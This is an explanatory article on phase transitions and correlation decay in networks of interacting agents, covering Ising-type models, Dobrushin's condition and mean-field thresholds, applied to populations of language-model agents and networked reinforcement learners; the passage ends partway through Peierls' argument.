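# Phase transitions in networks of interacting agents: when local influence stops dying out, and whether AI populations could reach that point

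## Agents, influence and thresholds: the basic picture

A phase transition is a sudden change in how a large system behaves when conditions change only slightly, as when water freezes. Populations of agents that react to one another, such as people with opinions, banks that lend to each other or AI programs that read each other's messages, can change in a similar way. When the agents influence each other weakly, what one agent does affects its neighbours but hardly anyone else. Past a certain strength of influence, the whole population can settle on one answer, or swing from one answer to the other, without a large outside cause.

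The mathematics comes from magnetism. In 1920 Wilhelm Lenz proposed a model of a magnet as a lattice of atoms, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. His student Ernst Ising solved the version on a line in 1925, and the model took his name. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls proved that the model has a phase transition, the first such proof for any system of locally interacting units (Friedli and Velenik, 2017). David Ruelle later worked out a rigorous general theory of phase transitions. Social scientists took up the model in the 1970s. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, traces its use from Wolfgang Weidlich's work on opinions in 1971, through Hans Föllmer's economic version of 1974, to William Brock and Steven Durlauf's later work on social interactions.

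### A population as a network

An agent is any unit that holds a state and updates it partly in response to other agents. The simplest state has two values, +1 and −1, which can stand for yes and no, buy and sell, or solvent and bankrupt. Agents are the points of a network, and a link joins two agents when the state of one can affect the other.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a language model (the kind of AI program behind chatbots) on a square grid whose edges wrap round, so that every agent has exactly four neighbours. The grids ran from 10 by 10 agents to 35 by 35. Each agent's state is either yes or no. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees the current states of its four neighbours and is asked which state it would like to have. Its reply becomes its new state. The set-up is useful because there is no right answer, so an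 agent has only its neighbours' states and its own tendencies to go on.

What matters about each agent is its response function, the probability that it says yes given what its neighbours are saying.

### The logistic rule

The standard response function is

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(K × S + h)))

where S is the sum of the neighbours' states. With four neighbours, S runs from −4 (all no) to +4 (all yes) in steps of two. K is the coupling: how strongly one neighbour's state pulls the agent. The field h is the agent's lean towards yes that does not come from its neighbours, and a negative h is a lean towards no. The table works out the chance of a yes for several values.

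| K | h | 0 of 4 say yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 8% | 23% | 50% | 77% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | under 1% | 2% | 50% | 98% | over 99% |

An agent with K = 0 ignores its neighbours, while one with K = 1 copies the majority almost every time. The lean moves a whole row up or down, and it can be personal or shared by all agents. Bouchaud splits an agent's incentive into a personal inclination, public information that reaches everyone equally, and the pull of peers. Here, h is the sum of the personal and public parts.

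Noise has no symbol in the formula because K and h already include it. Each is a raw pull divided by the amount of randomness in the agent's decisions, so doubling the randomness halves both. Every row of the table would be 50% if the noise were unlimited, and an agent with no noise would always follow the sign of K × S + h. Bouchaud suggests that people's choices are noisy because they overlook or misread public information and because their preferences change over time. The exact shape of the S-curve depends on how the randomness is distributed. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) points out that an agent follows exactly the rule above if it adds a random shock from the logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) to the sum of the pulls on it and goes with the sign of the total. Other bell-shaped distributions give a similar curve.

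The obvious source of noise in a language model is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Temperature is an awkward control, though. De Nobili found that raising it shrank both K and h, at rates that differed between models.

Researchers can test whether the rule describes AI agents without looking inside the model. De Nobili logged every update, sorted the updates by S and fitted a straight line to the log-odds of a yes; half the slope is K and half the intercept is h. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 groups of language-model agents that argued in writing. They fitted a rule of the same form to the groups' behaviour on some of the questions, then tested it on new questions and new networks. Their formula omits the factor 2, so their coefficients are twice the K and h used here. The fit is still an approximation,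 because a language model reads a string of words rather than a sum. De Nobili notes that its answer may depend on which neighbour said what, or on the order in which the prompt lists them.

### Flip one agent

Let the grid run for a while, then change one agent's answer from no to yes. How far away is the change still detectable?

Because the agents answer partly at random, any two runs would differ even if nothing were changed. One way to isolate a single agent's influence is to run two copies of the population with identical random draws, change one agent in one copy, and count the places where the copies later disagree. Physicists call this damage spreading. The result depends partly on how the experimenter uses the random draws to update the agents, so it doesn't measure the agents' influence alone. Vojta's *Chaotic behavior and damage spreading in the Glauber Ising model* discusses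 two procedures that give an agent the same chance of each answer but use the random draw differently. Under one, in Vojta's approximate calculation, a small difference spreads through the population even when coupling is too weak for any collective order. Under the other, differences seem to survive only where order exists.

It works better to pin the agent permanently, at yes in one copy and at no in the other, and compare how often a distant agent says yes in the long run. Unlike the first difference, this one is directly linked to the correlation between the two agents.

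Correlation here means the average of the product of two agents' states, minus the product of their separate averages. With no lean, both averages are zero, and a correlation of c means that the two agents agree a share (1 + c)/2 of the time. The subtraction matters once there is a lean. Two agents with h = 0.5 and no link between them each say yes 73% of the time, so they agree 61% of the time, yet their correlation is zero. (A lean that rises and falls for everybody at once is trickier: it produces correlation with no influence behind it. Pinning one agent would expose that, because nothing would happen to the other.)

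On a line of agents with no lean, the correlation between two agents r steps apart is exactly tanh(K) to the power r, where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, maps any positive K to a number between 0 and 1. *An exact alternative solution method of 1D Ising model with Block-spin transformation* (2018) rederives this result. Pinning one agent at yes instead of no raises the chance of a yes r steps away by tanh(K) to the power r. Each link passes on a fixed fraction of the effect, and that fraction is below 1 for any finite K, so on a line the effect always dies out.

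The effect dies out faster when K is smaller. At K = 0.3 the pinned agent shifts its neighbour's chance of a yes by 29 percentage points and the fifth agent's by 0.2. An experimenter would need several hundred thousand runs of each copy to tell a shift that small from chance. At K = 1 the fifth agent's chance shifts by 26 points, which about thirty runs of each copy would reveal. The twentieth agent's shifts by 0.4 points at K = 1 and by 48 at K = 2. The usual measure of this is the correlation length, the distance over which the effect falls by a factor of e (about 2.7). *Maximum Caliber Inference and the Stochastic Ising Model* (2016) gives it for the line as 1/|ln tanh(K)|, which is 0.8 steps at K = 0.3, 3.7 at K = 1 and 27 at K = 2.

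On a grid, unlike on a line, influence can travel between two agents by many routes at once. On an infinite square grid with no lean, influence no longer dies out with distance once K passes about 0.44.

### The local rule and the collective outcome

An order parameter is a population-wide quantity that distinguishes one collective state from another. For yes/no agents, the natural choice is the average state m, which runs from −1 (all no) to +1 (all yes). If 730 of 1,000 agents say yes, m is 0.46.

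With no lean, the rule treats yes and no alike, so m averaged over many runs must be zero at any coupling. Friedli and Velenik stress that a typical run need not be balanced. At weak coupling, each run stays near an even split. At strong coupling on a large grid, a run typically ends up mostly yes or mostly no, and these opposite outcomes cancel in the average. Experimenters therefore usually track the size of m and ignore its sign.

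The arithmetic is simplest in a well-mixed population, one where every agent can respond to every other. Nobody has to consult thousands of others for this to be realistic. Bouchaud's point is that the average itself is often public, as a sales figure, an opinion poll or a price. Write b for the total coupling, the summed pull of all the others on one agent. The logistic rule gives an agent an average state of tanh(K × S + h), and in a large well-mixed population K × S is just b × m, so the average opinion has to satisfy

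m = tanh(bm + h)

With h = 0 and b = 0.5, the only solution is an even split. Raising b to 1.5 makes the even split unstable, and the population settles at 93% yes or 93% no. Each agent's response function is the same kind of smooth curve in both cases. Bouchaud criticises economists' habit of modelling a population as one "representative agent" because the aggregate can change suddenly where isolated agents would have responded smoothly.

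We cannot tell from m alone whether agents have influenced each other. A population with K = 0 and h = 0.5 also has m = 0.46, even though no agent in it has influenced any other.

### Why a finite population has no true phase transition

Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large population can have a phase transition. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains why. When influence between neighbours is mutual and equal, each complete pattern of answers has a long-run probability proportional to a weight, exp(K × A + h × B), where A is the sum over linked pairs of the product of their states and B is the sum of all the states. A population of N agents has 2 to the power N patterns, and every average, including m, can be calculated from the logarithm of the sum of their weights. Each weight is a smooth, positive function of K and h, so any finite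 sum of them is also smooth and positive, with no jumps or kinks, but an infinite sum need not be smooth. This was not obvious to physicists in 1937, when the audience at a meeting could not agree whether this sum could explain a sharp transition and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

The argument depends on the weights, which AI agents may not have. According to *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025), social models lack the energy from which physicists derive these weights. The conclusion still holds for agents that follow the logistic rule. Each agent always has some chance of giving either answer, so a finite population can get from any pattern of answers to any other. Such a process has exactly one long-run distribution, which varies smoothly with K and h.

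A finite population has a finite-size crossover instead of a transition, a rounded change that gets steeper as the population grows. For example, the well-mixed population with b = 1.5 spends nearly all its time near 93% yes or 93% no. Suppose every agent has a lean of h = 0.001, which would make a lone agent say yes 50.05% of the time. The lean multiplies the weight of a pattern once for every agent, so its effect grows with N. A population of 100 spends about 54% of its time on the yes side, a population of 1,000 about 85%, and a population of 10,000 practically all of it. The change is smooth at every size, but at 10,000 an observer who moved h from −0.001 to +0.001 would find it hard to distinguish from a jump.

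These are long-run shares, and a population may take a very long time to reach them. Bouchaud shows that the time it takes to cross from the less favoured side to the other grows exponentially with the number of agents. A small group moves back and forth between the two sides, but a large one stays where it started for longer than anyone will observe it, even when the other side is better for everyone.

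To find crossovers in real or simulated groups, researchers usually measure the susceptibility, which is how far m moves per unit of a small push applied to every agent. The susceptibility peaks near a critical point, and the peak grows with the population. El and colleagues find such a peak in simulations of their fitted rule and call it "a finite-size analogue of a phase transition". They note in a footnote that a transition in the physical sense requires N to go to infinity.

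In practice, the important comparison is between the correlation length and the width of the network. A line of agents never has a phase transition, even at infinite length, but a short line can still behave nearly as a bloc. At K = 2, where the correlation length is 27 steps, the two ends of a line of twenty agents agree three times out of four, and pinning one end shifts the other by 50 percentage points.

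### The question for AI populations

Can AI agents that read one another's outputs, trade in the same markets or share a model reach a point where small local events affect the whole system?

Agents that read one another's outputs are the closest to the grid, and for them we need to know how large K is and how many others each agent reads. Some systems already in use are well-mixed by design. El and colleagues point to Mixture-of-Agents, in which every agent reads what all the agents wrote in the previous round. In a market, the agents need not read each other at all, because each trade moves a price that everyone sees. The price then acts as the public average m, and distance in the network no longer protects agents from one another's influence.

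A shared model, by contrast, contributes to h but not necessarily to K. Ten thousand copies of a program that leans towards yes will mostly answer yes, which will look like consensus, but changing one copy's answer does not change the others. Changing the program itself, or giving all the copies an input that shifts their lean, changes their answers together even though no copy has influenced another.

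## When the influence of distant agents fades

Few networks have as simple a formula for fading influence as a line does, so we need a definition of fading that applies to any network and a condition on the agents' response functions that guarantees that influence fades.

### One distant agent and a distant crowd

A population has correlation decay if there are numbers C and ξ such that the correlation between any two agents r steps apart is at most C × exp(−r/ξ). The same C and ξ must work for every population size, because any single finite population satisfies the bound if C is large enough.

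This definition covers only pairs of agents, but many distant agents together can have an effect that none of them has alone. On a square grid, 4r agents sit exactly r steps from a given agent. We can measure their joint effect by fixing the answers of all agents at distance r or more in some pattern, letting the agents inside respond, and recording the probability that the central agent answers yes, then repeating this with other patterns. The population has weak spatial mixing if the largest difference in this probability between any two patterns shrinks to zero as r grows. According to *Spatial Mixing for Independent Sets in Poisson Random Trees* (2015), this is equivalent to an infinite population having only one stationary state, which is a long-run distribution of answers that further updating leaves unchanged.

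The "largest difference" includes patterns that almost never occur, and these can matter. *Fast mixing and thermal phases from strong decay of correlations* (Yin and Khemani, 2026) gives the example of a grid with a very weak lean towards yes. With strong coupling, nearly everyone says yes and ordinary correlations die out quickly. But if everybody outside a block says no, the block will say no too, unless it is very large. The pattern weights from the previous section give a rough idea of how large. If a block of L by L agents is surrounded by no, switching it from all no to all yes creates 4L disagreeing links, which multiply the pattern's weight by exp(−8KL), while the lean multiplies it by exp(2hL²). The block therefore says no until L reaches about 4K/h, which is 400 agents when K = 1 and h = 0.01. An experimenter who measured only ordinary correlations would conclude that influence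 reaches just a few steps.

Strong spatial mixing is a stricter requirement. The two pinned patterns may include agents close to the centre, as long as the patterns agree on them, and the effect must still fade with distance from the agents on which they differ. A population can have weak spatial mixing without the strong form. *Approximation algorithms for two-state anti-ferromagnetic spin systems on bounded degree graphs* (2011) constructs an example on a tree where every agent leans towards no, just strongly enough to make distant agents irrelevant. Pinning one child of every agent at yes cancels part of the lean, so distant agents can influence the rest again.

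Two-dimensional grids are safer because the edge of a region is a line, and influence always dies out along a line. *A new perspective on the equivalence between Weak and Strong Spatial Mixing* (Ott, 2025) uses this idea to prove that weak mixing implies strong mixing for a broad family of two-dimensional models, provided the region has a reasonably smooth edge.

### Dobrushin's condition

In 1968 Roland Dobrushin found a test that needs only the response functions. Let c(i,j) be the largest change in agent i's chance of a yes that flipping agent j can cause, whatever the other agents are saying. If the sum of c(i,j) over all j is at most some number a below 1, with the same a for every agent i, there is only one stationary state. *Random ordering formula for sofic and Rokhlin entropy of Gibbs measures* (2017) states the theorem in this form. Under the same condition, influence at distance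 r is at most a to the power r.

We can calculate *a* for agents with four neighbours and no lean from the earlier table of response probabilities. At K = 0.1, one more yes among the neighbours raises an agent's probability of saying yes by at most 10 percentage points. Multiplying by four neighbours gives an *a* of about 0.4, so the condition holds. At K = 0.3, the largest increase is 27 points, so *a* is about 1.07 and the condition fails.

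The proof compares two copies of the population.

1. Choose an agent and pin everyone at distance r or more from it, to one pattern in the first copy and to another in the second. Let both copies settle into their long-run behaviour. Then go through the free agents in sweeps, updating each agent in both copies at the same moment.
2. Use one random number between 0 and 1 for both updates. The agent says yes in a copy if the number is below its chance of a yes there. The copies get different answers only if the number falls between the two chances, so the probability of a disagreement is the gap between them.
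3. To bound the gap, change the neighbours' answers from those in the first copy to those in the second, one neighbour at a time. Each flip of a neighbour j moves agent i's chance by at most c(i,j). Write d(j) for the probability that the copies disagree about j. After the update, d(i) is at most the sum of c(i,j) × d(j).
4. No d can exceed 1, so after one sweep every free agent has d at most a. In the second sweep, an agent with no pinned neighbours reacts only to agents whose d is already at most a, so its own d falls to a² or less. Each sweep carries the improvement one step further in. After r sweeps, the agent at distance r has d at most a to the power r.

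The two copies' chances of a yes differ by at most the probability that they disagree, which proves the bound. The bound holds for every pinned pattern, however rare. Sharing random numbers was a poor way to measure influence in the damage-spreading experiments, but here we only need an upper limit.

Without any pins, the same argument shows that two copies of the population with different starting answers disagree about a given agent with probability at most aⁿ after n sweeps, so the effect of the starting answers fades. The proof does not require influence to be mutual or patterns to have weights, so it also applies to AI agents for which neither is true.

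### How cautious the condition is

Under the logistic rule, flipping one neighbour changes an agent's chance of a yes by at most tanh(K), whatever the agent's lean. With four neighbours, the condition therefore holds when 4 × tanh(K) is below 1, or K is below about 0.255. If there is no lean, the limit rises to 0.275, because the change reaches tanh(K) only when the other three neighbours' answers sum to zero, and three answers of +1 or −1 cannot do that.

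On the square grid, influence dies out up to K of about 0.44. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it does not cover a good part of this range. Ott notes that mathematicians have proved strong mixing for the Ising model all the way to its critical temperature, on grids of any dimension. A later version of the test, the Dobrushin–Shlosman theorem, replaces single agents with blocks of agents. *On the Wasserstein distance and the Dobrushin uniqueness theorem* (2023) proves this theorem with the same kind of coupling.

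Dobrushin's condition is also conservative for agents on a line. At K = 1, the correlation at distance 10 is tanh(1) to the power 10, or about 0.066. Dobrushin's sum is tanh(2), or 0.964, which gives a bound of 0.69 at that distance, about ten times the actual correlation. If every agent also has a lean of h = 1, the sum is 1.52 and the condition no longer guarantees that influence fades, although on a line it always does.

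### What decay is good for

The first benefit is that averages become stable. If the correlations between agents have a finite sum, the population behaves like a smaller number of independent agents. For a long line of N agents with no lean, that number is N divided by exp(2K). At K = 1, a line of 10,000 agents fluctuates like 1,350 independent ones, so the share saying yes typically differs from 50% by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for agents who ignore each other. *Concentration inequalities for random fields via coupling* uses a coupling argument to show that large deviations are exponentially unlikely under Dobrushin's condition.

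Decay also makes small tests informative. On the grid at K = 0.2 with no lean, a is 0.76. An agent surrounded by everyone within 19 steps, 761 agents in all, has the same chance of a yes as it would in a grid of a billion, to within 0.4 percentage points, whatever state the billion are in. Without decay, we would have no reason to expect a trial with 761 agents to predict anything about the full population.

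If one agent on this grid gets stuck on yes when it should have said no, the fault changes the answers of fewer than 3.2 other agents on average, however large the grid is. This bound comes from adding up the disagreements in the proof along all routes, which gives a total of at most a/(1 − a).

Recovery from a temporary disturbance is fast too. If an attacker resets the answers of all million agents at once and then leaves, the chance that even one agent still gives a different answer because of the attack is below 1 in 1,000 after 76 sweeps. A billion agents would need 101 sweeps. *From Coupling to Spectral Independence and Blackbox Comparison with the Down-Up Walk* (2021) describes how small summed influences relate in general to copies of the system that converge. For agents whose long-run behaviour follows pattern weights, strong spatial mixing also guarantees a recovery time that grows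 only with the logarithm of the population. Yin and Khemani prove that recovery is fast under a weaker property, in which distant crowds lose their effect but influence may still travel along a frozen edge. They know of no example where crowds lose their effect quickly but the interior of the population recovers slowly.

None of these guarantees covers an input that shifts every agent's lean at once.

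### Deciding from local information

In the models so far, agents answer partly at random. *Correlation Decay in Random Decision Networks* (Gamarnik, Goldberg and Weber, 2018) instead studies a team that tries to maximise its total reward. Each agent picks from a finite list of options, and the team earns a reward for each agent's choice and another for each linked pair of choices. Chance determines the rewards beforehand, and the agents can see them. Finding the best combination of choices is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. The paper examines how well an agent can do if it considers only the part of the network near it.

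The authors work with a quantity they call the cavity. With two options, 0 and 1, the cavity B(u) is the team's best possible total if agent u picks 1, minus its best possible total if u picks 0. Agent u should pick 1 when B(u) is positive. On a tree, the cavity follows from those of the neighbours:

B(u) = g(u) + sum over neighbours v of [max(R(1,1) + B(v), R(1,0)) − max(R(0,1) + B(v), R(0,0))]

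Here g(u) is the increase in u's own reward when u picks option 1 instead of 0, R(x,y) is the link's reward when u picks x and v picks y, and B(v) is the cavity of v in the branch behind it, with u removed. Each bracket is the change in the best total reward from that link and branch when u switches from 0 to 1.

Loops complicate this because the branches overlap. Gamarnik and colleagues remove u and go through its neighbours in order. When they compute the cavity of one neighbour, they adjust the rewards of the earlier neighbours as if u had picked 1 and those of the later ones as if u had picked 0. The brackets then add up to exactly B(u) on any network.

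The full recursion would cover the whole network, but an agent can stop after r steps and fill in guesses for the cavities it has not computed. These guesses play the same role as the pinned crowd. The network has correlation decay, in the paper's sense, if the guesses stop mattering as r grows, meaning that the expected difference in the result between any two sets of guesses is at most some ρ(r) that goes to zero.

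If this holds, an agent that looks r steps ahead departs from the team's best solution with probability at most 2T² × √(2gρ(r)), where T is the number of options and g here is a constant that limits how often two options are nearly tied. With two options, g = 1 and a ρ that halves at every step, looking 21 steps ahead brings the probability below 1% in a network of any size. The bound on the team's total loss grows with the number of agents and links, so only the loss per agent stays small. The method also requires a lot of computation. With three neighbours and two options, each further step multiplies the work by up to six, so looking 21 steps ahead can take about 10¹⁶ operations per agent.

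One sufficient condition for the decay is that agents care much more about their own rewards than about their links. If the individual rewards for option 1 are spread evenly between −I₁ and I₁, the link rewards are spread evenly between −I₂ and I₂, and each agent has four neighbours, the condition is met when I₁ is more than 22.5 times I₂. Random differences between agents make influence fade here, as noise did before. They can also make an intractable problem manageable. Suppose the team must choose a set of agents, no two of them linked, with the largest total weight. If all weights are equal and agents have up to three neighbours, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best set (unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe). If the weights are random draws from an exponential distribution, influence fades and an efficient method exists. With enough neighbours per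 agent, the problem becomes hard again.

### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains agents by rewarding their actions. When there are many agents, each one's expected reward depends on the states of all of them, and the number of possible combinations of states grows exponentially with the population. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) considers networks, such as traffic lights or wireless devices, where an agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states. The paper defines an exponential decay property in terms of Q, the total future reward an agent can expect given the current states and actions of all agents. The property holds if changing the states and actions of agents more than κ steps away changes Q by at most c × ρ^(κ+1), where c is a constant and ρ is below 1. The agent can then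 ignore distant agents while it learns, with little loss of accuracy.

This property holds automatically if future rewards count for less than present ones. Influence needs at least one time step per link, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. But with γ = 0.99, the bound falls to 1% of c only about 460 links away, which is further than most networks extend. More importantly, discounting reduces the value of late rewards but doesn't change the influence itself, so a population that eventually tips as a whole can still have the property.

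Without discounting, the property has to come from weak influence. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, show that it can fail, since such networks can encode NP-hard problems like graph colouring. It holds if the influences on each agent's next state sum to at most some ρ below 1. This is Dobrushin's condition again, with the agent's own state and action counted among the influences.

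*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) loosens the earlier test, which assumes the worst possible actions even if no agent would ever take them. Suppose agent 2's next state copies agent 1's last action. The worst-case influence is total, but if agent 1 acts almost the same in every state, a change in its state barely affects agent 2. The paper therefore separates how strongly the environment reacts from how strongly the agents' policies react. The designer can control the policies' reactivity. For agents that choose by a softmax rule (a logistic rule for several options), doubling the temperature halves the bound on it. This also makes their behaviour more random, which usually means less reward.

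The same paper replaces the largest sum with the largest eigenvalue of the table of influences. In its example, agent 1 depends on its own past with strength 0.6, while agent 2 depends on its own past and on agent 1, each with strength 0.6. The sum for agent 2 is 1.2, so Dobrushin's test fails. But agent 2 does not influence agent 1, so influence cannot build up through feedback between them, and the largest eigenvalue is only 0.6. The eigenvalue test is therefore more sensible for AI systems arranged as one-way pipelines.

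Another follow-up, *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025), covers agents whose policies react to the states of other agents nearby. A difference can then cross several links in one time step, so the paper adjusts the decay bound for this faster spread. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to continuous quantities such as positions or voltages. Its basic decay rate again comes from the limited speed of influence.

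Even when ignoring distant agents does little harm, agents that learn separately may settle on a poor joint solution. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example with two agents. The pair receives a reward of 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. If each initially chooses *a* less than a third of the time, small improvements lead both to *b*, where they remain with half the possible reward. A strong enough bonus for random behaviour prevents this, but the agents then find the optimum of the reward plus the bonus, which may not be optimal for the reward alone.

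### A hard case: everyone linked to everyone

In a well-mixed group, every agent is one step from every other, so a definition based on distance doesn't apply. The group isn't necessarily safe just because each agent has almost no effect on any other.

In a group of 10,000 agents with no lean and a total coupling of b = 1.5, shared equally among all pairs, flipping one agent changes another's chance of a yes by at most 0.015 percentage points. An experimenter would need tens of millions of trials to detect this effect. Yet the group settles at 93% yes or 93% no. Over the very long run, with both outcomes included, the correlation between any two agents is 0.74.

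Dobrushin's condition handles this case correctly because it adds up the influences. Ten thousand influences of 0.00015 add up to 1.5, which is above 1, so the condition does not guarantee a single stationary state. If b is below 1, the sum is below 1 at every group size, and the group has a single stationary state near an even split. For well-mixed groups with no lean, the condition's threshold is exact, since alignment begins as soon as b passes 1.

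The total is also much easier to measure than its parts. An agent from this group has a 65% chance of saying yes after seeing a false report that 60% of the others say yes, and a 35% chance after seeing one that puts the figure at 40%. About thirty trials of each report would reveal this difference.

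## How the fading fails: critical points and multiple stable states

The threshold of b = 1 for well-mixed groups follows from the equation for their average opinion,

m = tanh(bm + h)

where b is the total coupling and h the lean. The physicist Pierre Weiss introduced the idea that each unit responds to the average in order to explain why magnets lose their magnetism above a certain temperature, which Pierre Curie had noticed in 1895. Physicists call the result the Curie–Weiss model. It gives an interesting but not fully accurate picture of real magnets, according to Duminil-Copin (2022), in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*. For groups in which everyone really does respond to the average, it becomes exact as the group grows.

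### One average opinion or three

The equation is easiest to solve with a graph, as in *Statistical Physics* (2013), a course for engineering students. For h = 0, the graph shows the straight line y = m and the S-curve y = tanh(bm). The group can settle wherever they cross. They always cross at m = 0, where the curve is steepest and has slope b. If b is 1 or less, the curve is no steeper than the line at m = 0 and flattens on either side, so they never cross again. If b is above 1, the curve first rises above the line, but it can't go higher than 1, so the line crosses it again at a positive value of m. There is a mirror-image crossing on the negative side.

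Only the outer two of these three solutions are stable. Suppose b = 1.2 and chance has left the group at m = 0.1, or 55% yes. As agents respond to each new average, m rises to 0.119, then to 0.142, and keeps climbing until it reaches about 0.66, or 83% yes. If the group starts at m = 0.9 instead, it falls to the same 0.66. With b = 0.8, a starting value of 0.1 shrinks to 0.080, then to 0.064, and so on towards an even split.

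The transition is continuous, but m grows quickly once b passes 1. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) uses the same equation for groups of language-model agents and gives the approximation m ≈ √(3(b − 1)) just above the threshold. Increasing b from 1 to 1.01 moves the group from an even split to 59% on one side.

| b | Share saying yes with no lean | Change in m per unit of lean | Lean at which the opposing state vanishes |
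|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | – |
| 0.8 | 50% | 5 | – |
| 0.95 | 50% | 20 | – |
| 1 | 50% | unlimited | – |
| 1.05 | 31% or 69% | 9 | 0.007 |
| 1.2 | 17% or 83% | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 7% or 93% | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2% or 98% | 0.1 | 0.53 |

### Large responses and slow recovery

The third column of the table is the susceptibility, which equals 1/(1 − b) below the threshold. If every agent is given a small lean h, their answers move the average by h. Everyone then reacts to that change, which adds bh, then to that addition, which adds b²h, and so on. The total is h × (1 + b + b² + …), or h/(1 − b). *Two-particle correlations and the metal-insulator transition* (2021) derives the same formula by differentiating the equation, and shows that the susceptibility becomes infinite exactly where the even split stops being stable.

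At b = 1, a small lean h produces an m of about the cube root of 3h, so the response is no longer proportional to the lean. A lean of 0.001, which hardly affects a lone agent, moves a large group at the critical point to 57% yes.

The same feedback makes the group slow to recover from a disturbance. A deviation of the average from an even split shrinks by a factor of e in 1/(1 − b) sweeps, where one sweep is one update per agent, on average. That takes 5 sweeps at b = 0.8, 20 at b = 0.95 and 100 at b = 0.99. Physicists call this critical slowing down. At b = 1 the decay is slower than exponential: after a large disturbance, m is still about 0.12 after 100 sweeps and 0.012 after 10,000. Well above the threshold, the group again recovers quickly from small disturbances, but it returns to whichever consensus it already held. At b = 1.5 the deviation from that consensus shrinks by a factor of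 e in under two sweeps.

Random fluctuations also grow near the threshold. In a group of 10,000 agents with b = 0.95, the share saying yes typically differs from 50% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for independent agents. Someone who cannot measure b directly could look for wide swings and slow recovery. These signs would help detect that a group is approaching b = 1 from below, but would not reveal that a group far above it has a second stable state.

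### Hysteresis and the time it takes to switch

Suppose a group with b = 1.5 has settled at 7% yes, and a common lean towards yes slowly builds up. The share saying yes rises only to 21% as h rises to 0.208, a lean that would make an isolated agent say yes 60% of the time. At that point the line and the curve only just touch on the negative side. With any more lean they no longer meet there, so the state in which most agents say no disappears and the group jumps to 96% yes.

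The group stays at 93% yes when the lean h returns to zero, and it jumps back down only when h reaches −0.208. Between −0.208 and 0.208 both states are stable, so the group's opinion depends on its history as well as on the current b and h. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The lean at which a state vanishes follows from the condition that the curve has slope 1 where it touches the line, or b × (1 − m²) = 1.

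Bouchaud found that the time a finite group takes to change sides by chance grows exponentially with its size. This happens because the group has to pass through an even split. We can calculate how unlikely that split is by multiplying the weight of evenly split patterns by their number. At b = 1.2 with no lean, the typical waiting time contains a factor of about exp(0.024N), which is 11 for 100 agents and about 30 billion for 1,000.

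Agents on a grid can also change sides when a patch of dissenters forms and spreads. By the previous section's estimate, a block of dissenters with sides longer than about 4K/h survives when everyone outside it disagrees. A larger block grows. If the lean favours yes but most of the grid is no, the grid stays that way only until a large enough patch of yes appears by chance. A bigger grid has more places for this to happen. A well-mixed group has no separate places where such a patch could form, so its unfavoured state lasts much longer.

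With no lean, neither side's patches have this advantage. A grid with strong coupling can change sides only if a boundary forms all the way across it, and the waiting time for this grows exponentially with the grid's width.

### Four neighbours, different thresholds

In a well-mixed group, only the total coupling b matters, but in a sparse network the arrangement of the links matters too. For example, if agents have no lean and four neighbours each, replacing those neighbours with a well-mixed crowd of the same total pull would put the threshold at 4K = 1, or K = 0.25. On an infinite tree, where no route leads back to its starting point, there is a single stationary state up to K of about 0.347. On a square grid, the threshold is K = 0.441. On a line where each agent responds to the two nearest agents on each side, there is no threshold.

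The value for the tree comes from holding every agent at distance r from the centre at yes and adding up their effects on the centre. Each agent's effect shrinks by a factor of tanh(K) per link, but there are 4 × 3^(r−1) of these agents, so while the effects are small their total is proportional to (3 tanh K)^r. The total fades with distance only if 3 tanh K is below 1. *Ising model on trees and factors of IID* (Nam, Sly and Zhang, 2020) states that, with d neighbours per agent, the stationary state is unique exactly when tanh K is at most 1/(d − 1).

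On a grid, many routes from one agent rejoin, so influence reaches fewer new agents at each step and needs stronger coupling to persist. Influence persists at the weakest coupling on a tree, where routes never rejoin. Sly (2010), in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, reports a proof by Mossel and Sly that populations under the logistic rule forget their starting state quickly on any network where no agent has more than d neighbours, provided (d − 1) × tanh K is below 1. For four neighbours, this allows K up to 0.347, compared with 0.255 under Dobrushin's condition. For twenty neighbours, it allows K only up to 0.053.

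### Why a grid can order and a line cannot

Ising suspected that his negative result for the line would also hold in higher dimensions, but Peierls proved otherwise. His argument starts with a large square grid in which every agent on the border is pinned at yes. The question is how likely the agent in the middle is to say no.

1. If the middle agent says no, it belongs to an island of agents who say no, and a closed loop separates the island from the agents who say yes around it. The length of the loop, L, is the number of links it crosses, and the two agents on each of these links disagree.
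2. Flip every agent inside the loop. The L disagreements become agreements, and all other links stay as they were. This multiplies the weight of the pattern by exp(2KL), so the probability of that particular loop is at most exp(−2KL).
3. Count the loops. A loop has at most three ways to continue at each step, so the number of loops of length L around the middle agent grows no faster than a constant times L × 3^L, as Külske (2025), in *The Ising model*, notes.
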